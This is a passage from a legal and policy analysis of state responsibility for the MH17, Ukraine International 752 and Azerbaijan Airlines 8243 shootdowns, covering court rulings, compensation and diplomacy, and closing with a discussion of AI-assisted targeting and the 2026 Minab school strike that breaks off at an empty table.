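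In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights concluded that either a member of the launcher's Russian crew or a separatist had fired the missile. It did not need to decide which, because it attributed the acts of both groups to Russia. It had already found, at an earlier stage, that Russia had effective control over the launch site. The Dutch criminal court had not had to decide whether the acts were legally attributable to Russia under the European Convention.

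The judges accepted the Dutch court's finding that the crew had fired intentionally, most likely believing that the aircraft was military. They considered whether the launch was lawful under the laws of war, which require forces to distinguish between civilian and military targets and to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule on distinguishing targets. The judges left that question open because nobody had shown that the mistake was reasonable.

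They had a technical reason to doubt it. A Buk launcher has its own radar, but alone it can positively identify only its own side's military aircraft. It classifies everything else as a "foe", whether a bomber or a Boeing 777. A full Buk unit also has a separate radar vehicle, which the crew in the field near Pervomaiskyi did not have. The judges held that using the launcher alone was unlawful unless the crew had some other accurate way to identify targets.

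Russia had refused to identify the crew or to let investigators question the commander of the 53rd Brigade. From this refusal and the other evidence, the judges inferred that nobody had made any further checks, and they called the launch an indiscriminate attack. An inference from silence is weaker proof than a witness's testimony, and Russian records might show that spotters were helping the crew, but only Russia could produce those records. The ruling therefore addresses Sen and Ahmad's worry about closed records, because Russia lost the chance to prove that the mistake was reasonable by keeping its evidence secret.

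The Court found a second breach of the right to life, which did not depend on what the crew believed. Russia had sent a weapon that could not distinguish airliners from military aircraft into an area where airliners were still flying. Its authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger, but they took none of the precautions the Dutch government had listed, which the judges called "the very minimum steps". The judges described this as a cavalier attitude to civilian lives.

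This second finding is more useful as a deterrent because it concerns choices officials made before the accident, such as sending the launcher without its radar vehicle and not warning airlines.

### Denial as a separate wrong

Two of the other violations were that Russia had not properly investigated the crash and had obstructed the international investigation. Russia's defence ministry ran its own inquiries, although the launcher belonged to its forces. The judges found that some of what the ministry published was "at best inaccurate and at worst a complete fabrication". Russia pointed out that the international investigators had refused its request to join them in 2015. The judges answered that it could have investigated by itself and passed on the results. They also found that the relatives had no effective legal remedy in Russia, and called the idea that a Russian civil court might establish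 the facts "fanciful".

The fourth violation the Court found, and the least expected, was Russia's inhuman treatment of the relatives, which Article 3 of the European Convention prohibits. The Court rarely finds this violation where a state has killed someone, because it treats the family's grief as part of the original wrong. It has usually found it where someone has disappeared and the authorities have dismissed the family's questions.

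Several circumstances made this case exceptional. Bodies lay in the open, the recovery took eight months, and relatives saw pictures of armed men handling the bodies. Police told one family sixteen times that searchers had found more remains. Relatives wrote to the Russian authorities, including President Putin, and received either no answer or a false one. Russia's lawyers had argued that disputing the facts in court could not amount to inhuman treatment. The judges did not deny a government's right to defend itself, but they counted Russia's false information, its refusal to help and the treatment of the bodies against it.

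The best evidence that the denials did harm comes from University of Groningen psychologists who analysed relatives' statements at the Dutch trial. The relatives mentioned the attitude of the Russian authorities more often than any other source of further suffering. One said, "if only they took responsibility and admitted it was all a horrible accident". Relatives who chose to address the court may have felt more strongly than those who did not, but their statements suggest that many families wanted an admission, which no ex gratia payment would have given them.

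Other governments had misled relatives without legal consequences. The Soviet Union hid the flight recorders of Korean Air Lines 007 for nine years, and no court ever ruled on it. Under the 2025 judgment, concealment can itself breach the European Convention, but only for member states, and Russia had already left. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Moscow would ignore the ruling because "we consider it void", according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*.

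### Russia's appeal to the International Court of Justice

Russia did, however, appeal the ICAO decision to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It was the first case Russia had started at the court, which listed it as number 201. According to AP (2025), the foreign ministry said it contested the decision "on all grounds".

Russia's appeal has nine grounds, which are legal, procedural and factual. On the law, Russia argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict, that Article 3 bis has no independent force in wartime and that the launch did not breach the laws of war (JURIST, *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*). It also disputes that it is responsible for whoever fired and argues that the Council exceeded its powers, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Its procedural grounds are unfair treatment and an improper standard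 of proof. On the facts, Russia says that the investigators were biased and disregarded its evidence, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025).

For years, Russian officials blamed a Ukrainian crew, but Russia's application suggests that separatists had captured the launcher from the Ukrainian army. If so, the separatists may have fired it, and Russia's defence would depend on where the launcher came from and who controlled the separatists.

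Russia also blames Ukraine for leaving its airspace open. The Dutch Safety Board agreed that Ukraine should have closed it, but Ukraine's failure to do so would not free Russia from responsibility. It is also unlikely to reduce what Russia owes the Netherlands and Australia, since neither country nor the passengers contributed to the danger.

#### Does the Convention apply in war?

Russia's main legal argument relies on Article 89, under which the Convention does not affect the "freedom of action" of belligerent or neutral states in wartime. Russia reads this as excluding military action from the Convention altogether. If the judges agree, the Council had no dispute to decide, and the rest of the appeal hardly matters.

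Pezzano replies that a state cannot use a war it started to escape its treaty duties. He relies on the International Law Commission's articles on how armed conflict affects treaties, which bar an aggressor from suspending a treaty for its own benefit. But he concedes that the argument would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned the 2022 invasion as aggression, but no comparable body has said the same of Russia's part in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

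A more immediate difficulty is that Article 89 protects the freedom of action of states affected by a war, yet Russia says it took no action in 2014. Russia can argue both positions in the alternative, as lawyers often do, but they are awkward to combine. Similarly, the men convicted in the Netherlands could not claim the immunity of soldiers, partly because Russia denied that they were fighting for it.

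Attribution may be Russia's stronger ground, because the ICJ's test for attributing a militia's acts to a state, from the Nicaragua case, is stricter than the European Court's approach. If a Russian soldier fired the missile, the test does not matter. If a separatist did, Australia and the Netherlands may have to show that Russia directed the operation. Nobody has publicly identified the person who fired, but a Russian crew with the launcher would be strong evidence of control.

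#### What the judges can review

The ICJ has decided three earlier appeals from the ICAO Council, all about jurisdiction. Iran's case over Flight 655 was also partly an appeal from the Council, but it ended with the 1996 settlement. The MH17 case is therefore the first in which the judges can review a Council decision on whether a state broke the Convention.

In *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2020), a dispute between Qatar and its neighbours, the International Court of Justice treated its task as deciding whether the Council had reached the correct result. It saw no need to annul a legally correct decision because of procedural faults. This weakens Russia's procedural grounds, as does Russia's decision to leave the proceedings before the Council voted.

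Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the judges to re-examine both law and facts but to defer somewhat to the ICAO Council's view of the evidence. Otherwise, he argues, the ICAO proceedings would be only a preliminary step. The case for deference is weaker than he suggests, because the Council consists of diplomats and relied on reports that the Netherlands, one of the parties, had helped to produce. The judges could avoid this problem by examining the evidence themselves, much of which the Dutch criminal court had already tested.

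The appeal is moving slowly. In June 2026 Maksim Musikhin, head of the Russian foreign ministry's legal department, told RIA Novosti (2026) that Russia would soon have to file its written case. The Netherlands and Australia would then reply, and he expected long hearings to follow. On 5 November the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the case had reached the merits, by which she probably meant the exchange of written arguments, according to the Russian news agency Prime (2026). Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal* reports that Australia has called the appeal "deplorable" and promised to resist it.

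#### Is the ICAO decision suspended?

Zakharova also said, correctly, that the appeal had "frozen" the Council's decision. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, a decision on whether an airline is complying with the treaty normally stays in force during an appeal, but decisions on any other matter "shall, if appealed from, be suspended until the appeal is decided". The MH17 case concerns a state's use of a missile, so the decision is suspended, and Russia has no duty to negotiate under the order of 30 June while the appeal lasts.

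Suspension does not cancel the finding or affect the European Court's judgment. Russia did not need it to avoid negotiating, because the foreign ministry had already said that it would not recognise the Council's decision. If the ICJ upholds the decision, its ruling will be final and binding. Australia and the Netherlands could then ask the Security Council to enforce it, but Russia could veto any measures.

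### Who has paid

| Who | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines | Confidential | Settled with most families in 2016 |
| The three convicted men | More than €16 million | The Dutch court cannot make them pay |
| Russia, under the ICAO order | Left to negotiation | Suspended during the appeal |
| Russia, under the European Court's judgment | Not yet decided | Russia has said it will not pay |
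| The Dutch government | More than €220 million | Spent on dealing with the disaster |

Most of the families' compensation has come from the airline, as it did after the loss of Korean Air Lines 007. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline owes proven damages of up to about $170,000 for each passenger whether or not it was at fault. It also owes proven damages above that amount unless it shows it was not negligent. Most families settled with Malaysia Airlines in July 2016, just before the two-year deadline for suing it.

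The Dutch government's MH17 costs have reached €220 million (The Hague Insider, *Dutch government's MH17 costs rise to €220 million*, 2026), or about €740,000 for each person killed. The total is more than the United States paid all the Iranian families in 1996, even after inflation. The comparison shows how expensive it is to pursue a government that denies responsibility, although the Dutch total covers the whole response to the disaster, not only the legal cases.

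The European Court of Human Rights has not yet decided what Russia owes the Netherlands. In July 2025 it postponed the question and separated the Dutch case from Ukraine's so that it could deal with each claim on its own. More than 500 relatives also have their own cases there, which the Court can now take up, according to its *Q&A* (2025). Russia has told the Court that it will not pay any award made after 15 March 2022.

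An award would add to the more than €3.3 billion that Russia already owes under earlier Strasbourg judgments, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026). In 2026 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly proposed paying such awards from a fund that would draw on Russian state assets, and letting claimants enforce them in national courts. Governments would first have to deal with sovereign immunity, which generally protects a state's property abroad.

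The relatives of Quinn Schansman, an American citizen killed on Flight 17, sued Sberbank and other financial firms in New York, accusing them of handling money for the separatists. Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, claimed immunity, but an American appeals court rejected that defense in February 2025 because the case concerned commercial transactions. The suit has gone further than the Korean Air Lines families' claims against the Soviet Union, which American judges dismissed, but it concerns financing rather than the shootdown itself and has not yet produced any money.

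### The value of a finding without payment

Russia has paid the families of Flight 17 nothing despite the rulings against it, whereas the United States paid the families of Flight 655 without a ruling on responsibility. Russia never offered a payment, so the Netherlands did not give one up to pursue the rulings. A government that pays ex gratia normally still has to admit some connection with the deaths, as the United States and Ukraine did before they paid. Russia denies any part in the launch, so even a voluntary payment would undermine its position.

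The rulings have given the relatives an official account of who was responsible, which many had asked for. They also strengthen the Dutch and Australian claims if Russia ever wants to settle its debts in Europe, perhaps as part of an agreement to end the war in Ukraine. Such negotiations could also hurt the families, because governments could trade their claims for something else, as Iran gave up its case in 1996.

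The rulings have so far been a weak penalty. They came eleven years after the shootdown, and by then Russia had left the Council of Europe and other governments had imposed far heavier sanctions on it over the invasion of Ukraine. Before 2022, Russia paid many of the smaller sums that the Strasbourg court awarded to individuals, so an earlier judgment might have had a better chance of being paid at least in part. In September 2026, the five governments behind the criminal investigation marked the anniversary with the *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which called for full cooperation and reported no payment.

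## Ukraine International 752 and Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2020 to 2026

Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran on 8 January 2020, while the Netherlands and Australia were still negotiating with Russia over Flight 17. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny, and it crashed in Kazakhstan. Iran admitted its mistake after three days but is still contesting the claims of four governments. Russia took more than nine months to acknowledge its missiles' role. It then agreed to compensate Azerbaijan, but it has paid nothing for Flight 17.

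### A launcher under the flight path

On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who ran the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad. At about 2:00 a.m. on 8 January the Guards fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that American troops used. Expecting the United States to strike back, they placed Tor-M1 launchers around Tehran. These vehicles carry their own radar and short-range missiles. One stood near the town of Bidganeh, along the usual routes of airliners using Tehran's main airport.

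Iran neither closed its airspace nor warned pilots. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, later said he had asked for a closure and been refused. This and most of what follows about that morning come from the *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023), which Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom filed at the International Court of Justice. It argues the claimants' case, but its sequence of events relies largely on Iran's own accident report and Iranian officials' statements.

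Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, took off at 6:12 with a flight plan that Iranian authorities had approved. Two minutes later the launcher near Bidganeh fired at it, and again thirty seconds after that. The cockpit recorder picked up the voices of passengers and crew after the first explosion. All 176 people aboard died.

The dead included 81 Iranians, 57 Canadians, 13 Afghans, 11 Ukrainians, 10 Swedes and 4 Britons, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). Iran counts dual nationals as Iranian, and so says that most of the victims were Iranian. This matters legally because a government traditionally cannot claim for the death of a citizen against a state whose nationality that person also held, although the International Law Commission would allow the claim if the claimant state's nationality was predominant.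 The four governments partly avoid this problem by relying on duties that do not depend on the victims' nationality, such as the duty to prosecute offenders.

### Three days of denial

On the day of the crash, a transport ministry official and an armed forces spokesman denied that a missile had hit the aircraft. On 9 January the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said that credible intelligence pointed to a surface-to-air missile. The head of Iran's civil aviation organisation, Ali Abedzadeh, replied the next day that "no missile has hit the plane".

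Hajizadeh later admitted that he had known since early on 8 January that one of his missiles had hit something, and that he had told the authorities it was very possibly an Iranian aircraft. The armed forces' General Staff then put everyone who knew "in quarantine" and forbade them to talk. The military leadership therefore concealed what had happened, though it is unclear how much civilian officials such as Abedzadeh knew when they issued their denials.

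Shortly after 7:00 a.m. on 11 January, the General Staff announced that its forces had shot down the airliner by mistake. President Hassan Rouhani called it an "unforgivable mistake". Iran had little chance of hiding the truth for years, as the Soviet Union had hidden the Korean airliner's flight recorders. The wreck lay on land near Tehran, thousands of small holes in it matched the fragments of a Tor missile, and Ukrainian investigators had been in the city since 9 January. A foreign newspaper had also published a resident's video of a missile hitting an aircraft. Iran has never explained the timing of its announcement, but these pressures are enough to account for it.

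Much of the evidence was gone by the time Iran admitted shooting down the plane. Bulldozers had pushed debris, soil and belongings into piles, and looters had stripped the site. Iran kept the flight recorders until July 2020, when it sent them to France to be read, according to *The Case Timeline*, a chronology by PS752 Justice, the association of victims' families. The three days of lying set off street protests in Iran, and security forces broke them up violently.

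The shootdown did not lead to further fighting between Iran and the United States. President Trump said within hours of the crash that Iran appeared to be standing down, and the next day he told reporters that someone might have made a mistake. The commander of the Guards, Hossein Salami, told the victims' relatives that the dead were "martyrs" who had helped prevent a war. Nothing in the American record supports this claim, since Trump signalled restraint before any government had publicly blamed a missile.

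### Operator error and ten convictions

According to Hajizadeh, the launcher's operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to decide. In March 2021 Iran's accident investigators added a technical cause, that the launcher's radar was misaligned by 105 degrees (Human Rights Watch, 2023). This error would have shown the airliner in the wrong part of the sky, so the operator would not have seen that it was climbing out of the airport.

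This account of mistaken identity is plausible, but it rests on Iranian military information that nobody else could check. Human Rights Watch points out that the investigators did not resolve the inconsistencies a United Nations expert had already raised. A shortage of time also does not easily explain the second missile, although a crew trained to fire twice might have done so without reconsidering.

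Canada's forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a planned attack. It blamed civilian and military officials for failing to protect the airspace and for a command system that failed to stop the launches. An Ontario judge had ruled a month earlier that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, and in January 2022 the court awarded C$107 million to the relatives who had sued. The ruling is weaker evidence of intent than it appears, because Iran did not take part, so nobody tested the relatives' case, and because Canadian law lifts a foreign state's immunity for terrorism but not for a mistake abroad.

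Iran charged ten members of its armed forces in April 2021 and tried them in a military court over twenty closed hearings. On 16 April 2023 the court sentenced the launcher's commander to thirteen years, of which ten were enforceable. The judiciary's website attributed the shot to "his misplaced belief that the discovered target was hostile", according to *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison*. The Ukrainian outlet Babel lists some of the other sentences: one year for crew members, three years for the officers responsible for the system and its command post, and up to two years for the commander of a Tehran air-defence base.

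The sentences Iran announced are far harsher than the American navy's response to Flight 655, in which no officer received even a reprimand. But Iran has never named the ten, so outsiders cannot confirm that anyone went to prison. It charged no senior official, and Hajizadeh and Salami never faced a court before Israel killed them in June 2025. Many relatives withdrew their complaints before the verdict, saying they did not recognise the military court. The four governments said the trial had brought neither truth nor justice.

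The Dutch judges in the Flight 17 case held that the same kind of error was no defence to murder, but they regarded the defendants as civilians. The Iranian crew were soldiers guarding their own capital, and the Iranian court found that their offence was firing without permission and without care. The lack of permission does not help Iran in international law, because a state is responsible for its soldiers even when they disobey orders.

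### A fixed price for each victim

Iran's compensation offer became less generous during 2020. That autumn the head of its aviation authority told a state news agency that Iran had accepted responsibility for its mistake and would pay "full compensation" under international regulations, DW reported. In December the cabinet set a flat $150,000 for each victim. Ukraine replied that the amount was a matter for negotiation and that Iran also had to bring those responsible to justice, according to RNZ.

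The sum of $150,000 per victim was the same as the United States had paid in 1996 for each Iranian victim who earned no wage, and half what it had paid for each wage earner. After inflation, it was worth about 60 per cent of the first amount and less than a third of the second. The total for all 176 victims was $26.4 million.

In January 2022 Iranian officials said they had transferred compensation to some families, The News International reported. According to Ukrinform's *Iran begins paying compensation to families of those killed*, the Iranian embassy in Kyiv said the payments were for both foreign and Iranian victims. No public record shows how many relatives accepted. Iran did not ask the other governments to agree to the amount first, so the payments did not end their claims in the way the American payment of 1996 had ended Iran's claims over Iran Air 655.

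Ukraine International Airlines may end up paying more compensation than Iran. In 2024 an Ontario court held that the airline was negligent in letting the flight leave Tehran that morning, which removed the limit on what it owed the relatives who had sued in Ontario.

### Four governments and two treaties

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom have acted together almost from the start. Afghanistan joined their coordination group in January 2020 but is not among the claimants. In June 2021 the four sent Iran a formal notice of claim, demanding an apology, transparent prosecutions, compensation and the return of the victims' belongings. Iran, which at first preferred to talk to each government separately, answered that it had already dealt with every aspect of the case. In January 2022 the four declared negotiation futile.

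They then needed a body with the power to hear their case. Iran had not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so they turned to two treaties with their own dispute procedures. The Montreal Convention of 1971, on crimes against civil aviation, allows a state to go to the ICJ if the other side has not agreed on arbitration within six months. The Chicago Convention, which contains Article 3 bis, sends disputes first to the ICAO Council.

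| Proceeding | Main claim | Iran's objection | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, from 4 July 2023 | Iran failed to prevent the attack, investigate it properly and prosecute in good faith | The Court has no jurisdiction and the claim is inadmissible | Merits suspended since January 2025; the four replied to the objections in May 2025 and await a ruling |
| ICAO Council, from 8 January 2024 | Iran used weapons against a civil aircraft | The four never negotiated genuinely, and Britain has no standing | Council rejected the objections on 17 March 2025; merits paused by Iran's appeal |
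| Iran's appeal to the ICJ (Case 198), from 17 April 2025 | Brought by Iran: the Council was wrong to accept the case | The same two, and an unfair vote | The four filed their reply on 27 March 2026; hearings come next |

Iran used the Montreal Convention against the United States over Flight 655, and the United States objected that the treaty does not cover armed forces. The 1996 settlement left that objection unresolved, so Iran is free to raise it too. Whether it has done so is unknown, because the Court normally keeps written arguments confidential until the hearings.

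The treaty also covers only people who destroy an aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", and Iran says its crew made an error. The Dutch court reasoned that a person who fires at the wrong aircraft still means to kill whoever is in it. That reasoning is hard to apply here, because if the Iranian operator really thought he was firing at a cruise missile, he believed nobody was aboard. The four governments may have stronger claims about what Iran did afterwards, such as clearing the crash site and trying the crew in secret, although Iran could reply that the duty to prosecute arises only if someone committed an offence under the treaty.

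Article 3 bis does not mention intent, which is one reason to bring the second case. The ICAO Council rejected Iran's objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions, two votes more than it needed. In its appeal to the International Court of Justice, Iran complains that the four states bringing the case would negotiate only if it first admitted breaking the treaties. Brazil's delegate said such a condition did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. Iran also argues that the Council contradicted itself by calling the talks hopeless and then inviting the parties to resume them.

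Iran's complaint about preconditions has some merit, but Iran had repeatedly told the four states that there was nothing left to discuss. In the 2020 dispute between Qatar and its neighbours, the judges accepted that a state need not go on negotiating when talks have no realistic chance of success, so Iran would have to show that this case is different.

Iran's objection to Britain is narrower. Iran says Britain never proved that any British nationals were aboard, and it has found a real irregularity in the Council's decision. The members voted on a text that gave Britain standing as a state "concerned in a disagreement", but the decision Iran received three weeks later called Britain "specially affected". The Council also held one vote on two separate objections, despite protests from Iran and Brazil. These faults reflect badly on a body of diplomats acting as judges, but the ICJ has been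 reluctant to overturn a correct result on procedural grounds. Even if Iran won this point, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine could continue without Britain.

Iran has gained more time than Russia did because it appealed at once, while Russia waited for the ruling on the merits of the Flight 17 case. If the judges reject Iran's appeal, the Council will still have to hear the merits, and Iran could then appeal again. Almost seven years after the shootdown, no international court has ruled on whether Iran broke the law.

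In September 2022 the families' association also asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, to examine the attack. Iran is not a member, but the aircraft was registered in Ukraine, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction. The prosecutor has not announced an investigation. In June 2023 Iran sued Canada at the ICJ for allowing terrorism lawsuits against Iran.

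Other governments imposed few penalties that they tied to the shootdown. Canada listed the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation in June 2024, as the victims' families had long urged. But the government also cited the Guards' links with armed groups abroad, so the shootdown was only part of the reason.

### Investigating one's own missile

The clearest rule change concerns accident investigations. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the state where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, so Iran led the inquiry into its own missile strike. After six years of lobbying by the families' association, with Canada's support, the ICAO Council adopted an amendment on such conflicts of interest in 2026, which takes effect in November 2028. The amendment could make the next inquiry more credible, but it cannot stop soldiers from bulldozing a crash site in the first hours.

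Iran closed its airspace within hours when Israel attacked it in June 2025, as did Israel, Iraq and Jordan. The same precaution in January 2020 would have saved Flight 752, and governments can close airspace without admitting anything about the past. Russia did not close the airspace around Grozny in time in December 2024, when Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 approached the city while air-defence crews were firing at Ukrainian drones.

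### From Grozny to Aktau

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, an Embraer 190, was trying to land at Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, when fragments from a Russian missile damaged it. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea and crashed while trying to make an emergency landing near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Thirty-eight of the 67 people aboard died. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* identifies the weapon as a Pantsir-S1, a short-range system that Russia uses against drones.

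Moscow first attributed the crash to a collision with birds, according to razomua.media's *Moscow Admits*. Azerbaijani officials spoke of "external interference", pointing to holes in the fuselage and the jamming of satellite navigation signals over Russia. On 28 December President Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, for the accident having happened in Russian airspace, without saying what had caused it. He admitted that air defences had been working when the airliner tried to land, but did not take responsibility for the crash, according to Fortune's *Putin apologizes to Azerbaijan and admits Russian air defense was working* (2024).

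Aliyev did not accept this. He said publicly that Russian fire had hit the aircraft by mistake and that Russian officials had tried to cover it up. He demanded that Russia admit its guilt, punish those responsible and compensate the state, the victims' families and the injured. Because he called the shooting a mistake, Russia could agree to these demands without admitting to a deliberate attack.

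Azerbaijan then put pressure on Russia without breaking any treaty. Its airline stopped flying to several Russian cities, at first for safety reasons. In February 2025 the government closed the Russian cultural centre in Baku, officially because of its legal status, and in May Aliyev stayed away from the Victory Day parade in Moscow. In July he said Azerbaijan was preparing to go to international courts and, citing Flight 17, was ready to wait ten years. By then the two governments were also quarrelling over the deaths of two Azerbaijani brothers in a police raid in Yekaterinburg. That dispute caused some of the hostility that summer, including the arrests in Baku of journalists from a Russian state outlet.

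### What Russia conceded

Putin gave a fuller account when he met Aliyev in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, on 9 October 2025. He said that Russian forces had fired two missiles at Ukrainian drones and that a technical malfunction had caused the missiles to explode about ten metres from the airliner. He apologised, promised compensation and said that anyone at fault would be punished.

If this is true, Flight 8243 belongs with Siberia Airlines 1812, which a stray Ukrainian missile destroyed in 2001, rather than with the three core cases, in which a crew chose the wrong target. A malfunction is also the least embarrassing explanation for Russia, because it implies no error of judgement. Only Russia's launch records, which outsiders have not seen, could show whether the missiles failed or the crew mistook the airliner for a drone.

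The two governments then disagreed about whether insurance payments counted as compensation. Russia's foreign ministry said that a Russian insurer had already paid 1.003 billion roubles (about $12 million) for the aircraft and 358.4 million roubles (about $4.4 million) to the victims and their families. Azerbaijan objected that this money was due under an insurance contract and was not compensation from the Russian state. In December 2025 the Azerbaijani foreign minister, Jeyhun Bayramov, said that Russia's closure of its criminal case raised "very serious questions".

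Azerbaijan and Russia settled on 15 April 2026. Azerbaijan's version of the *Joint Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026) attributes the crash to "the unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace. The English version from the Russian news agency TASS uses the slightly blunter phrase "an unintentional strike". Both governments announced an "appropriate settlement", including compensation, but the statement gives no sum, does not mention punishment or a breach of international law, and does not call the air-defence system Russian. It is still the first joint document in which Russia has attributed the loss of a foreign airliner to an air-defence system on its territory.

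On 17 July Bayramov announced that Azerbaijan would soon resume the direct flights it had suspended (The Moscow Times, *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash*, 2026). Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said the same day that the two governments had settled every question about the crash (Mironov, *РФ и Азербайджан урегулировали все вопросы, связанные с авиакатастрофой AZAL*, 2026).

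### Why Azerbaijan got an admission and the Netherlands did not

Russia had less to concede in the Azerbaijani case than over Flight 17. To accept the Dutch account of Flight 17, it would have to admit that it sent a missile launcher into Ukraine while denying any part in the war there. In the Azerbaijani case it admitted only that an air-defence crew had hit the wrong target, or that a missile had failed, during a drone attack on a Russian city. Russia also had no claim against the airliner to defend, since it was a scheduled flight with permission to land. China was in a similar position in 1954, when it quickly admitted shooting down the Cathay Pacific airliner.

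Denial was also less useful to Russia than it had been after the downing of Flight 17. The Azerbaijani airliner came down in Kazakhstan, where Russian officials did not control the wreckage. Its tail was largely intact, photographs of the holes in the aircraft circulated within hours, and 29 survivors could describe what they had heard. The wreckage of Flight 17 had lain for months on land that Russia's allies held.

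Azerbaijan also still had leverage over Russia. Russia's road and rail route south to Iran runs through Azerbaijan, and Russia, cut off from Western markets, has few friendly neighbours. The Netherlands had no comparable leverage by the time its legal case matured, because it had already joined every round of European sanctions over Ukraine. Russia could not improve relations with the Netherlands much by admitting the truth about Flight 17. The Dutch government also wanted a legal finding against the Russian state, which Azerbaijan never insisted on.

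It helped that Aliyev could bargain alone. Azerbaijan had lost its own aircraft and many of its citizens. Russian citizens were also among the victims, and Kazakhstan, where the airliner crashed, made no public demands of Moscow. By contrast, Flight 17 carried citizens of many countries, and five governments ran the criminal investigation. A group is stronger in court but slower to settle, because every member has to accept the terms. The four governments pursuing Iran have the same difficulty, which may be why Iran first wanted to deal with them one by one.

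The war in Ukraine caused the accident and gave Moscow a reason to avoid another dispute, but it also gave Azerbaijan reasons to stop pressing its case. An anonymous expert quoted by JAMnews thinks that Baku softened its position after a ceasefire between the United States, Israel and Iran left the Iranian government in place, because it did not want to confront Tehran and Moscow at the same time. The dates fit this explanation, but it rests on one person's interpretation.

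In return, Azerbaijan gave up its demand for punishment. Russia has announced no prosecution. The same expert says some of the Russian servicemen linked to the shot have since been promoted, but this is unconfirmed. Aliyev's threat to take Russia to an international court lapsed with the settlement, so no judge is likely to decide whether a malfunction would have excused Russia.

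## AI accidents, 2023 to 2026: how far the airliner cases apply

In the three core airliner cases, a person picked a target and fired. By December 2026 no government had admitted that an AI system had led it to kill foreign civilians by mistake, so there is no exact equivalent. The closest evidence is one American strike in which AI may have played a part, some non-lethal incidents at AI companies, and legal writing about hypothetical accidents.

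### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that Iranian state media counted 168 dead, most of them children.

The Pentagon was choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Maven identified top-priority targets and helped officers choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes and takes in data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first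 day.

Nobody has shown that either system suggested the school. Air Force Times reports that the building stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them, sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Futurism, citing the New York Times, a preliminary inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread and the military's systems did not share information. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cautions that the military did not necessarily use Claude for this attack.

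Officials told the New York Times that the strike was "human error" whatever the inquiry found about the software. But software can contribute to human error, as when an officer approves a machine's suggestion without looking at current satellite pictures. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot know whether that happened at Minab.

The error closely resembles the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which also came from outdated data. In 1999 the United States apologised within days and agreed within months to pay compensation for the deaths. In late June 2026, by contrast, President Trump said that he had not read the Pentagon's report and that "I don't think it was us", according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). By mid-September his administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor released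 the findings. The United States wanted a trade agreement with China in 1999, whereas in 2026 it was fighting Iran and had much less to gain from an admission.

In March, 46 Democratic senators demanded an explanation for the school strike, and more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target. On 13 July lawmakers were still demanding the Pentagon's findings (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on 27 March, and in September its fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in the city of Lamerd. The mission called for full reparations, but its report is not binding, and Central Command denies responsibility for Lamerd.

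The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This finding rules out a stray missile but does not show that the officers knew the building was a school. The case also provides little evidence about escalation, because the two countries were already at war.

### When a machine's mistake breaks the law

The American law professor Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, has examined what the law would require if a machine did choose the target. She found very little scholarship or state practice on how careful a state must be before it lets software use force in self-defence. In her hypothetical example, State A owns a fleet of armed underwater vehicles that stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles when their software detects an attack.

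| Accident | What happens | If the test is "objective reasonableness" | If the test is "abundance of caution" |
|---|---|---|---|
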